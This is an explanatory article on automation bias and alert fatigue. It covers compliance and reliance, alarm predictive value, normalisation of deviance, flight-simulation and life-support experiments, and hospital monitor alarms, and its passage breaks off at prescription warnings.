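# Automation bias and interface design: how alerts, prompts and defaults shape human oversight of machines

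## What automation bias is and how alerts shape behaviour

A driver reaches a junction where a sign marks the road ahead as closed, but follows the satnav's route straight on. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. The term came from aviation research, especially NASA's simulated flight experiments on following a computer's advice. It is now also used in medicine, military studies and the EU AI Act, which has a rule on automation bias.

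The driver at the junction makes a commission error, which means following an automated aid's wrong advice when better evidence is available. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, give the example of a pilot on autopilot who lets the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alert sounds, although the altimeter shows the drift. They count an error as automation bias only if evidence against the machine was available, so a pilot who follows a wrong instruction that nothing in the cockpit contradicts makes an error that is not automation bias. They also exclude evidence that the operator could reach only with unreasonable effort, for example because of a bad display or an impossible workload.

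Automation complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, usually while busy with other tasks. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review that the two overlap and that both result from how people allocate attention. People with several tasks give less attention to a system that has worked well so far. If it then fails without an alert, they miss the failure. If it gives wrong advice, they may not look at the instruments that contradict it, or may look without taking them in. The review left open how many commission errors happen this way and how many happen because people see the contrary evidence but give it too little weight. It also found more bias with aids that recommend a specific action than with aids that only help analyse the situation. Divided attention cannot fully explain automation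 bias, though, because a later review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found it in people who had only one task, such as reading a heart trace.

### Compliance and reliance

Many automated aids can only give an alert or stay silent. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished two responses to such an aid. Compliance is acting as if there is a problem when the aid gives an alert, and reliance is acting as if all is well when it doesn't. A guard who walks to the door when the alarm rings is complying, and a guard who reads a newspaper while it is quiet is relying.

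False alarms and misses should affect people's behaviour differently. How much attention an alert deserves depends on its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true. Every false alarm lowers this share, so false alarms should mainly reduce compliance, with people answering alerts late or not at all (the "cry wolf" effect). How much trust silence deserves depends on the negative predictive value, the share of silent periods in which nothing is wrong. Every miss lowers that share, so misses should mainly reduce reliance, and people go back to watching the instruments themselves at the expense of their other tasks.

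When dangers are rare, even a good detector scores very differently on the two measures. For example, a detector might monitor 10,000 events, of which 100 are dangerous, and catch 95% of the dangerous events while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Silence | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alerts are true, a positive predictive value of 16%. Silence is right 99.9% of the time. The general formula comes from Bayes' rule. If π is the share of events that are dangerous (the base rate), s the share of dangerous events that the detector catches and q the share of harmless events that it flags, then

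PPV = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies this formula to systems that flag people as suspects and describes a "base-rate trap", in which harmless cases are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alerts than true ones. Raising sensitivity hardly helps, because even if the detector in the example caught all 100 dangers, the positive predictive value would rise only to 17%. Cutting the false flags from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 66%, but the usual way to do that is to set a stricter threshold, which also misses more dangers. Where one event in ten is dangerous, 68% of the same detector's alerts would be true.

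Five in six of the detector's alerts are false, and about one worker in six will find that their first ten alerts are all false. A worker who double-checks when the detector is silent will find a missed danger about once in 1,900 checks. With experience, workers will therefore tend to ignore the alerts and trust the silence, even if they judge the detector's accuracy correctly.

Whether they should ignore the alerts is another matter, because it depends on what the errors cost. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, set out the standard calculation from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. A person should act when their own observation favours danger over safety by at least the factor

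β = ((1 − P) / P) × (cost of a needless response / cost of a missed danger)

where P is the probability of danger before the person looks. Suppose a missed danger costs 20 times as much as a needless response. Without a detector, P is 1% and β is about 5, so the person should act only on fairly strong evidence. After an alert P is 16% and β drops to about 0.26: act, unless what you see points to safety by roughly four to one. After silence β is about 94. On these costs an alert that is false five times in six still deserves a response, and someone who has learned to wave it away is making an expensive mistake. If a missed danger cost only three times as much as a needless response, it would be sound to wait for some evidence of one's own.

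### How far the two responses are separate

People follow this scheme only in part. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students a joystick task and, lower on the same screen, a hard-to-read gauge. The students had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range. One group worked unaided. The others had a spoken alert that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses, and they knew which kind of error to expect. The aid prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge whenever the alert was silent. Yet their joystick work in those periods was clearly worse than that of students with the perfect aid, which suggests they kept checking the gauge. They also took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect aid and 0.37 seconds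 for those whose aid was prone to misses. False alarms therefore hurt both compliance and reliance, while misses hurt only reliance.

The set-up may have exaggerated this. The aid prone to false alarms sounded in 72 of 80 trials, so a student had good reason to glance at the gauge in advance. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation but point out that early glances should have made responses faster. They also suggest that false alarms make people think less of the whole system because a false alarm is obvious at once, whereas a miss can pass unnoticed.

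Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tried to remove that difference. Sixty students judged whether a blurred grid of digits contained a 3. They saw a red or green cue before each image, and feedback after each answer made both kinds of error equally visible. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no effect on how students treated the red ones, but the accuracy of the red cues did affect their use of the green ones. Students relied on the green cues when 95% of the red cues were right but gave them no weight when only 75% were, although the green cues were right 90% of the time in both groups. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, reported the same asymmetry in response times and concluded that compliance and reliance are "separate, but related, forms of trust".

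Other experiments find that false alarms and misses have more separate effects. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, with 88 participants in a flight task, false alarms changed only compliance and misses changed only reliance. In the newest test, *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people watch for drone collisions and made the two kinds of error equally noticeable. Compliance was higher with the aid prone to misses, and reliance was higher with the aid prone to false alarms. However, this compares two faulty aids, so false alarms could still have reduced reliance, but by less than misses did. Dixon's students also agreed with a correct silence more often with the aid prone to false alarms (92%) than with the one prone to misses (82%).

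Meyer's main effects look solid, though false alarms sometimes reduce reliance as well. Users of the detector in the worked example might stop trusting even its silence in a laboratory study like Wiczorek's, where half the images contained the target and the students learned the right answer every time. This seems less likely on an ordinary job, where a person who double-checks a silence nearly always finds nothing and has other work to do.

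Compliance with alerts does not closely track the false-alarm rate. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports an experiment in which people ignored warning sounds whether or not the sounds were fairly reliable, and cites simulator studies in which compliance was similar at different false-alarm rates.

### Repetition, urgency and defaults

A low positive predictive value gives people a reason to discount an alert. People can also respond less to a signal without any such reason, simply because it keeps recurring without consequence. This is habituation, and it happens with a ticking clock as well as a warning. Alert fatigue is the broader effect in the workplace, where people respond more slowly, less often or less carefully after many alerts, most of them false or irrelevant. Irrelevant alerts matter as much as false ones. *From Sensing to Sense-Making*, on wearable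 health sensors, notes that people ignore, silence or work around even technically correct alarms when they come too often and are not specific enough.

An urgency cue is a feature of a signal, such as pitch, speed, colour, wording or a countdown, that tells people how fast to act. It can make people notice an alert they had begun to ignore, but it also leaves them less time to check whether the alert is true. Timing involves a similar trade-off. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* notes that the earlier a warning comes, the more likely the threat is to disappear, making the warning false.

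*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI in pathology, finds contradictory earlier results on whether time pressure makes people follow machines more, and suggests that the answer depends on the task. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 aided estimates, an expert replaced a correct figure with a wrong one from the AI. Time pressure did not make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors considerably larger.

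A default is what happens if the user changes nothing. It can shape behaviour without any signal because leaving it alone takes no effort. Organisations create defaults too, through their rules on overrides. An override is a person's decision to dismiss an alert or reject a system's recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that where staff must justify every override but no acceptance, the machine's output becomes the standard against which people have to defend their own judgement. People may then follow a system they do not trust. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers that the paper cites, many doubted that risk-assessment tools predict behaviour well but preferred to use them because this lowered the professional risk of a decision. A low override rate is therefore not enough to tell whether people trust a system or are protecting themselves.

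### Normalisation

Normalisation happens when a new way of acting becomes ordinary and people stop examining it. The best-known study of it concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* retells the history. Engineers knew there was a problem with the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping between the segments of the booster rockets. They added a heat-resistant putty, the shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to see the seals as an acceptable risk. Hours before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

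The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this pattern the "normalisation of deviance", in which departures from a rule or standard become accepted because nothing bad follows. She had found in the archives that the apparent violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules", as she told Times Higher Education, although she had expected to find managers breaking the rules under pressure to launch. Over several years, engineers and managers had together arrived at a view of the seals that let them carry on. The word "deviance" therefore reflects an outsider's view, since each step looked like procedure to those inside. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a US health agency's summary of Vaughan's book, stresses a habit of minimising or explaining away unwelcome test results.

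Detectors of rare dangers give workers plenty of the experience that drives this process. In the example above, a worker can dismiss an alert unread without consequence five times in six. Each time seems to be further evidence that the check was unnecessary, and a colleague who joins a year later may learn the shortcut as the normal way to do the job.

### Whether "bias" is the right word

Following a mostly reliable aid is often the best choice. Suppose an aid answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time, a person manages 80%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 23 cases out of 100, and the aid will be right in 19 of those. A person who always follows the aid will abandon a correct judgement in the other four, which count as commission errors. That person will still be right in 95 cases, compared with 80 for someone who never follows it.

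People in experiments often rely too little on automated aids. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) compared 127 people's use of a diagnostic aid with the best possible use and found that they fell short throughout, especially when the aid was most reliable. The students in Wiczorek's experiment would have scored higher by always following the cues. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants agreed with an aid in 87% of all trials and in 71% of the trials in which it was wrong. The overall figure is weak evidence of blind trust, since someone who ignored a good aid and judged well alone would also often agree with it.

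*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses more neutral terms than "bias". Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Under these definitions, a person who always accepts advice that is wrong four times in 100 still over-relies those four times, though they may have had no way to tell when the advice was wrong.

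Jovchevski and colleagues defend the term "automation bias" by distinguishing a weak and a strong form. In weak automation bias, people follow the machine without consulting available evidence. This is negligence, and it can be a moral failing when lives are at stake. In strong automation bias, people consider the contrary evidence but still follow the machine, treating its judgement as more credible simply because it comes from a machine. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that such deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task they cannot check. A reviewer objected that the supposed cases of strong bias may all be like this, with people who are unsure of themselves sensibly deferring to a system that performs better.

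The reply uses the example of a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy. An AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that its training data include too few people with such incomes, but defers to it because it has generally done well. This gap in the data changes the arithmetic above. If the system were right only 60% of the time about such applicants, an officer who is right 80% of the time would be right in nearly three out of four disagreements. Whether to defer therefore depends largely on whether the person has a reason to think the machine handles this particular case badly.

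The paper's best evidence that people defer without such a calculation is a trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues in 2024. Among players who had judged their partner very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so on advice labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. The pathology experiment is weaker support, because a wrong outcome does not by itself prove that the trust was excessive. Jovchevski and colleagues count its 38 harmful reversals as strong automation bias, but in another 29 cases the experts improved their estimate by switching to the AI's, and nobody measured how confident the experts were.

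The paper objects to strong automation bias on grounds of autonomy as well as accuracy. A radiologist who is convinced that a nodule needs further tests, but discharges the patient because the software classed it as benign, acts against their own belief. The paper concedes that this argument covers only people who are confident in their own view. It also identifies a slower harm to staff, who may stop seeing themselves as fit to decide after working long enough under a machine's authority. Their self-doubt becomes increasingly accurate through deskilling, as they lose abilities they no longer use because the machine does the work.

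The other part concerns the duty to exercise judgement where lives or basic interests are at stake. Human oversight depends on a person to notice and correct an automated system's errors. It exists so that somebody can answer for the decision with reasons about the case, and the system's being usually right is only a reason about the system. Jovchevski and colleagues consider an error by a deferring human morally more troubling than the same error by a machine with full authority to decide. They propose prompts and warnings that make users reflect before they accept an output. A related design, cognitive forcing, makes people think first, for example by requiring their own judgement before showing them the machine's.

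This argument from duty is the stronger of the two because it holds even where deference gives more accurate results. But where the machine really is better, a human's independent judgement will harm some people. The argument also assumes that the human has something to add. Douer and Meyer measure a person's causal responsibility as the share of the uncertainty about their action that remains once the system's output is known. The share is zero if the output fully determines the action and one if the output makes no difference. Their model predicted people's actual share well in two laboratory experiments, and it implies that a person working with a far more capable system will have a small share, whatever role the organisation has formally given them. Participants who were poor at the task kept more responsibility than was optimal because they relied too little on a system that was better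 at it than they were.

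## NASA's simulated flight experiments on following a computer's advice

In *Automation*, a final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka asked whether a computer that watches the instruments makes people miss things they would have noticed without it. Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, ran the main experiment with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, and they published it in 1999. The trade publication Aviation Today called the experiment the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help.

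Eighty students each made eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. Most of their attention went to using a joystick to keep a marker for their aircraft on a moving target. They also had to watch a map and four gauges. Whenever the aircraft passed a coloured triangle on the map, they had to press a button. If a gauge went into its red zone, they had ten seconds to press that gauge's button, but if three gauges went into the red at once, they had to press a reset button instead. Each student faced 100 such events.

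Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events in a corner of the screen and displayed which button to press. It failed to announce six events, gave a wrong instruction on another six, and handled the other 88 correctly. Skitka therefore puts its reliability at 94% for announcing events and 94% for giving correct instructions. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail in either way and that the gauges and the map were always right.

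The table gives the average number of correct responses.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 on which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 (by subtraction) |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events without the aid and 2.44, or 41%, with it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted each one. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

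The aid still raised the total score by five points. It added about 11 correct responses on the events it handled properly and cost about six on the other twelve, so it was a bad bargain only if errors on those twelve events cost roughly twice as much as ordinary ones. In a real cockpit they easily could. Skitka argues that aids will always fail in some situations their programmers did not foresee, and those may well be the dangerous ones. (The comparison is slightly unfair to the aid. Students without one seem to have received full marks on the six events with wrong instructions, which they never saw, although they handled only 82% of ordinary events correctly.)

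The aided students' total was almost exactly what the aid would have scored alone. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* notes that people with an aid usually score between their own unaided score and the aid's, so this was a good result by ordinary standards. But if the aided students had handled the aid's twelve failures as well as the unaided students did, they would have scored about 95.

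### Why overtrust does not explain the errors

The students underestimated the aid, so overconfidence in it does not explain their behavior. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were right. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) reports that people often underestimate imperfect automation, possibly because they expect machines to be flawless and react strongly to each error. It adds that people often rely on a flawed aid anyway, to save effort for other tasks.

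The students also remembered that the gauges were always right, so they had no reason to follow the aid when it contradicted a gauge, however good the aid was. But to notice a contradiction, they had to look away from the joystick task and check the gauge. Of the aid's 94 messages, 88 were correct, so a student who checked them all would have found an error about once in 16 checks. Students could have skipped the checks because they so rarely found an error, even without a high opinion of the aid.

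Beliefs about the aid mattered to some extent. Students who thought wrong instructions from it were more common tended to make fewer omission errors (a correlation of −0.35) and fewer commission errors (−0.44). Errors were most strongly linked to agreement that the aid let students "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map, which had a correlation of 0.44 with omission errors and 0.66 with commission errors. The students answered these questions after the flights, though, so some may have been describing what they had noticed themselves doing.

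Handing over the monitoring to the aid did not make students more accurate with the joystick, and they found the whole task just as difficult as students without the aid did.

### Not looking or not believing

The flight task could not show whether students failed to check the gauges or saw them and preferred the computer's advice. Skitka therefore gave another 200 students written scenarios that included both the gauge readings and the computer's report. In one, a pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of this scenario, which varied how often the computer and the gauges were right and how far away the nearest airport was. Similar scenarios involved a car and a nuclear reactor.

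Each student's choices gave a score from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer). The scores averaged 0.01 for the aeroplane, −0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the reactor, although in the aeroplane scenario one cluster of students leaned towards the computer and another towards the gauges. When the two sources differed in reliability, students mostly followed the more reliable one. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they act before checking, not because they value the gauge readings less.

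In the car and reactor scenarios, one source indicated that action was needed and the other that it wasn't. Students leaned towards acting, whichever source indicated it. Computer aids mostly prompt people to act, so this leaning may account for some of the commission errors in the flight task. Skitka calls it a bias, but that seems too harsh a word for the students' choices in the reactor scenario. Suppose the computer, which is right 80% of the time, reports overheating, and the gauges, which are right 90% of the time, show nothing wrong. If overheating had a 50% chance beforehand and the two sources err independently, the chance that the reactor is overheating is still 31%. Most people would shut it down at those odds if leaving it running might release radioactivity, and students favoured action most in the version with that risk.

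None of these students had to operate a joystick. The scenarios therefore show how people weigh conflicting evidence once it is in front of them, which is only part of an operator's job.

### A second person, a prompt and a lesson

Skitka also tested remedies on 144 students in the flight task. Some flew alone and others in pairs. Half saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. In training, some students heard that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they must. A third group heard that they must and also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them.

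Only the lesson about the errors reduced commission errors. Students who received it followed, on average, 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those told only that they must check and 3.84 for those told that they could. Nothing reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

This pattern makes some sense, because an instruction from the aid gives people an occasion to check something, while avoiding omission errors takes constant watching for unannounced events. The word "Verify" came with both right and wrong instructions, so it didn't indicate which ones needed checking. Even the students who had the lesson followed more than four in ten wrong instructions.

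The second crew member may have had too little chance to help. Only the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot had to do 75 two-digit multiplications to simulate a real co-pilot's other duties. People also tend to try less hard when they share responsibility. Skitka cites an experiment in which people working in threes made more than twice as many errors when spotting flashes on a screen as they did alone. A companion study at NASA Ames found automation bias in two-person crews of professional pilots too, but it had no lone pilots for comparison.

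### Three routes to a commission error

Unlike the flight task, the task in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) recorded which instruments students consulted. At the Berlin Institute of Technology, engineering students supervised AutoCAMS, a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. When something broke, an alarm came on and an automated aid named the fault, such as a leaking oxygen valve. To check this diagnosis, students clicked on a tank, flow meter or history graph, which then showed its reading for ten seconds. Most faults took two to four readings to confirm. Meanwhile, the students had to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute. The experimenters had warned them that the aid was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

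In the first experiment, 42 students worked with an aid that gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Eighteen of the students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

Seven of the 18 had not opened all the readings they needed. The other 11 had opened every one and still ordered the wrong repair. The time students spent on each reading hints at why. Those who caught the error spent much longer than usual, as people do when something doesn't fit. Those who accepted the diagnosis spent no longer than they had on the earlier faults, when the aid had been right.

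For the second experiment, with 88 new students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it, and they had got there by different routes:

- Six had not checked everything they needed to.
- Four had looked without seeing. They had opened all the readings but could not report them correctly. Three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, although the meter had shown a much lower value.
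- One had discounted the contrary evidence. This student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, followed it anyway and could give no clear reason.

These numbers are small, and a questionnaire cannot fully distinguish failing to take in a reading from misremembering it a moment later. The timing in the first experiment makes a failure to take in the reading more likely, as does the fact that only four of the 77 students who caught the error had trouble recalling what they had checked.

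The results mostly support Skitka's conclusion that commission errors are failures of attention. They also suggest that strong automation bias is rare in this kind of task, since at most one of the 11 students showed it. But they weaken Skitka's hope that designers could prevent the errors by making other information as noticeable as the computer's advice, because some students opened the right readings themselves but failed to take in what they saw. For an organisation that wants proof of human oversight, a log showing that someone opened the relevant data is therefore weak evidence that they checked it.

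### The effect of having seen the aid fail

The aid had given half of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of these 44 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. An earlier study by Bahner, Hueper and Manzey found a similar benefit from letting people experience failures in training.

The early failure also lowered students' trust, which recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned. Over the two-hour version of the session, they opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for students who had not seen a failure. A survey of how much staff trust a system may therefore be a poor measure of how carefully they check it.

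Manzey and colleagues had also expected a long run of correct diagnoses to make people careless. But among students who had not seen a failure, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after twenty. This is the opposite of what they had predicted, though the difference is too small to mean much.

It is a little surprising that failures helped so much, because the students in Skitka's flights met twelve of them and kept making errors. Feedback is a likely reason for the difference. In AutoCAMS the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair order, so students learned that the aid had misled them. In the flight task, students received feedback on their practice flights, but those who later followed a wrong instruction may never have found out, in which case the failure could hardly have taught them to check the aid.

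### Whether more automation makes the bias worse

The aid in the first Berlin experiment came in three versions. The simplest only named the fault, another also listed what to do, and the most automated one named the fault and carried out the repair as soon as the student confirmed the diagnosis.

The students' commission errors did not increase with the degree of automation. The rates were 43% with the simplest version, 50% with the one that listed actions and 36% with the most automated one. Each group had 14 students, so these rates represent six, seven and five people, which is too few to rule out a real difference.

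Earlier studies had found a difference between levels of automation. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or tail. Wrong information from an aid harmed their decisions more when the aid also recommended a response than when it only identified the kind of icing. Rovira and colleagues found something similar in a military command task in 2007. The Berlin result may differ because the error there was accepting the diagnosis, which was the same in all three versions. The extra automation only affected the steps after that.

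Students with the most automated version identified faults faster, in 21 seconds on average instead of 28, partly because they checked less. For the most complicated faults, confirming the diagnosis meant adjusting the system and watching how it responded, and they tended to skip this step.

They also missed out on practice. When the experimenters took the aid away after two hours, students who had been doing the repair work themselves had become better at keeping the oxygen level stable. Those with the most automated version had become slightly worse at it, but no worse at diagnosing faults. This is a small case of deskilling, limited to the part of the job that the machine had taken over.

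### Professional pilots

Experienced pilots make these errors too. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports tests of pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The experimenters reminded the pilots of five signs of an engine fire besides an alert message. The alerting system then falsely reported a fire, and virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards they said that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

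Some pilots defended the decision by recalling several of those other signs, though none had been present. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this "phantom memory" and suggests that experience can make it worse, because experienced pilots tend to see what they expect to see. The Berlin students' report of a normal nitrogen flow was a similar false memory, and in both cases the memory agreed with the machine's diagnosis.

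In the 1998 study, making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Mosier takes this as a sign that accountability encourages careful analysis. That may be right, but Mosier and colleagues found the link only after the fact, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check the automation. *Check the box!* (2023), on AI in personnel selection, cites a flight-simulation study in which responsibility for overall performance or for accurate decisions did reduce automation bias. Professional pilots may already feel so responsible that an experimenter's instructions add little.

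Pilots investigate when they notice conflicting information. In a 2007 study by Mosier and others, contradictory information led them to take longer over a diagnosis and check more instruments. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly and made more wrong diagnoses.

A display can also hide the conflict. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed into mountains near Strasbourg. The crew apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode where their setting, "−33", meant 3,300 feet per minute. Mosier points out that the two set-ups look very much alike in the cockpit. A pilot who glanced at the display to confirm the descent could easily have seen what they expected.

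The student experiments are good evidence about causes, because they compared people doing the same task with and without an aid, or with and without an earlier failure. They tell us much less about how often professionals make these errors. Even within AutoCAMS, the share of people who accepted a wrong diagnosis ranged from 21% to 75% in two studies before the 2012 paper. Skitka's students had ten minutes of full practice, and no real aircraft was at risk. The Berlin students were closer to real operators, with hours of training and a test to pass, but they had only an afternoon to get to know the aid. Manzey and colleagues note that habits at work develop over months and years, and suspect that their experiments understate the loss of manual skill.

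The aids in these experiments also failed unusually often. Skitka's students faced twelve failures in little more than an hour. Someone whose system fails once a year gets far fewer reminders to check it and, judging by the Berlin results, is more likely to accept its errors.

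## Alarms and drug warnings in hospitals

In the flight and life-support experiments, people made mistakes because they trusted aids that were usually right. Hospital staff mostly have the opposite problem. Their alarms and pop-up warnings seldom require action, and staff ignore most of them. This is called alert fatigue, or alarm fatigue when the signal is a sound.

### Bedside monitors

A bedside monitor tracks vital signs such as heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen. It sounds an alarm when a value crosses a set limit or the heart's rhythm looks abnormal. It also sounds a technical alarm when it loses the signal, such as when an electrode comes off.

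Alarm limits start at default values. At the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, doctors chose one of four ready-made profiles according to the child's age, and nurses needed a doctor's order to change a limit. In three Swedish emergency departments, nurses could adjust the limits themselves. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports that, according to staff there, this rarely happened, although they saw the need for it.

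A looser limit would mean fewer false alarms but more misses. Wiczorek and Meyer note in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* that designers usually minimise misses for safety, so most aids are prone to false alarms. Makers also have little reason to do otherwise, because a missed cardiac arrest can kill a patient and ruin a product's reputation, while a false alarm takes up a minute of a nurse's time.

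*Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* (Wunderlich, Frey and colleagues, 2024) reports about 122 alarms per bed per day in two standard intensive care units in Berlin in the winter of 2020–21. Eleven of these were red alarms, for possibly life-threatening events, and 108 were yellow, for values outside their limits. Two makeshift units for Covid patients had 151 alarms per bed per day, and twice as many technical alarms as the standard units. The counts leave out ventilators, dialysis machines and drug pumps, so staff heard more alarms than this. In the Swedish departments, about 340,000 of the 396,000 alarms in two months were technical.

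Estimates of how many alarms need action vary widely. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, put the share in intensive care at under 23%. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) cites earlier studies in which 72% to 99% of alarms needed no action. Some of the most careful figures come from Philadelphia. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), filmed 40 children there and their monitors for 210 hours. They counted an alarm as valid if it correctly showed the child's condition, and as actionable if it also led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation at the bedside.

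| Alarm | Intensive care: valid | Intensive care: actionable | Ward: valid | Ward: actionable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation | 83% | 39% | 24% | 2% |
| Heart rate | 95% | 1% | 87% | 0% |
| Breathing rate | 81% | 14% | 48% | 1% |
| All patient alarms | 76% | 13% | 39% | 1% |

Three in four intensive care alarms were true, but only about one in eight mattered. Almost none of the heart-rate alarms were useful, even though nearly all were correct. Better sensors would not help much with those, because the alarm limits are wrong for the patient. For a nurse deciding whether to get up, the relevant positive predictive value is the share of alarms that need action, which was one in a hundred on the ward.

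### How nurses choose which alarms to answer

When no clinician was in the room, the nurses in the film study took a median of 3.3 minutes to respond in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. They responded more slowly if the same patient had set off many useless alarms in the previous two hours. This is consistent with alarm fatigue, but a busy shift could also produce both the alarms and the delay, and Bonafide and colleagues had too few patients to adjust for workload.

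The team then filmed 100 children and 38 nurses on one unit for 551 hours, this time adjusting for such factors. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that useless alarms in the previous two hours no longer made a difference to response time. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable. Nurses responded in 1.2 minutes to alarms for a lethal heart rhythm and in 10.4 minutes to others. They took 6.3 minutes if the child was alone and 11.7 if family was in the room.

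These differences mostly make sense as guesses about danger, since a parent at the bedside can call for help. The guesses were also good. Nurses reached the actionable alarms in under a minute on average, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* But there were so few of these alarms that we can learn little from the average about the rare one that a nurse misjudges.

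Nurses may have learned over time to respond more slowly to alarms. Those with less than a year in the job took 4.4 minutes to respond, while the others took 8.8. Newcomers may not yet have learned which alarms they can ignore, or they may be more anxious.

*Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026) reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, linked poor alarm management to patient deaths in a 2013 alert. The Commission also named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in the alarm-related events it knew of. *Translation and psychometric evaluation of the Chinese version*, a paper on an alarm fatigue questionnaire, attributes 566 alarm-related deaths in the databases of the Joint Commission and the US Food and Drug Administration to alarm fatigue, but this total cannot show how many of the patients would have lived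 if staff had heard fewer alarms beforehand.

### Warnings about prescriptions

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, software compares the order with the patient's record. A warning may pop up if the drug interacts with another the patient takes, the patient has a recorded allergy to it, or the dose looks wrong. The rules for these warnings come from package leaflets, clinical guidelines and expert advice, and the hospital can often change them.

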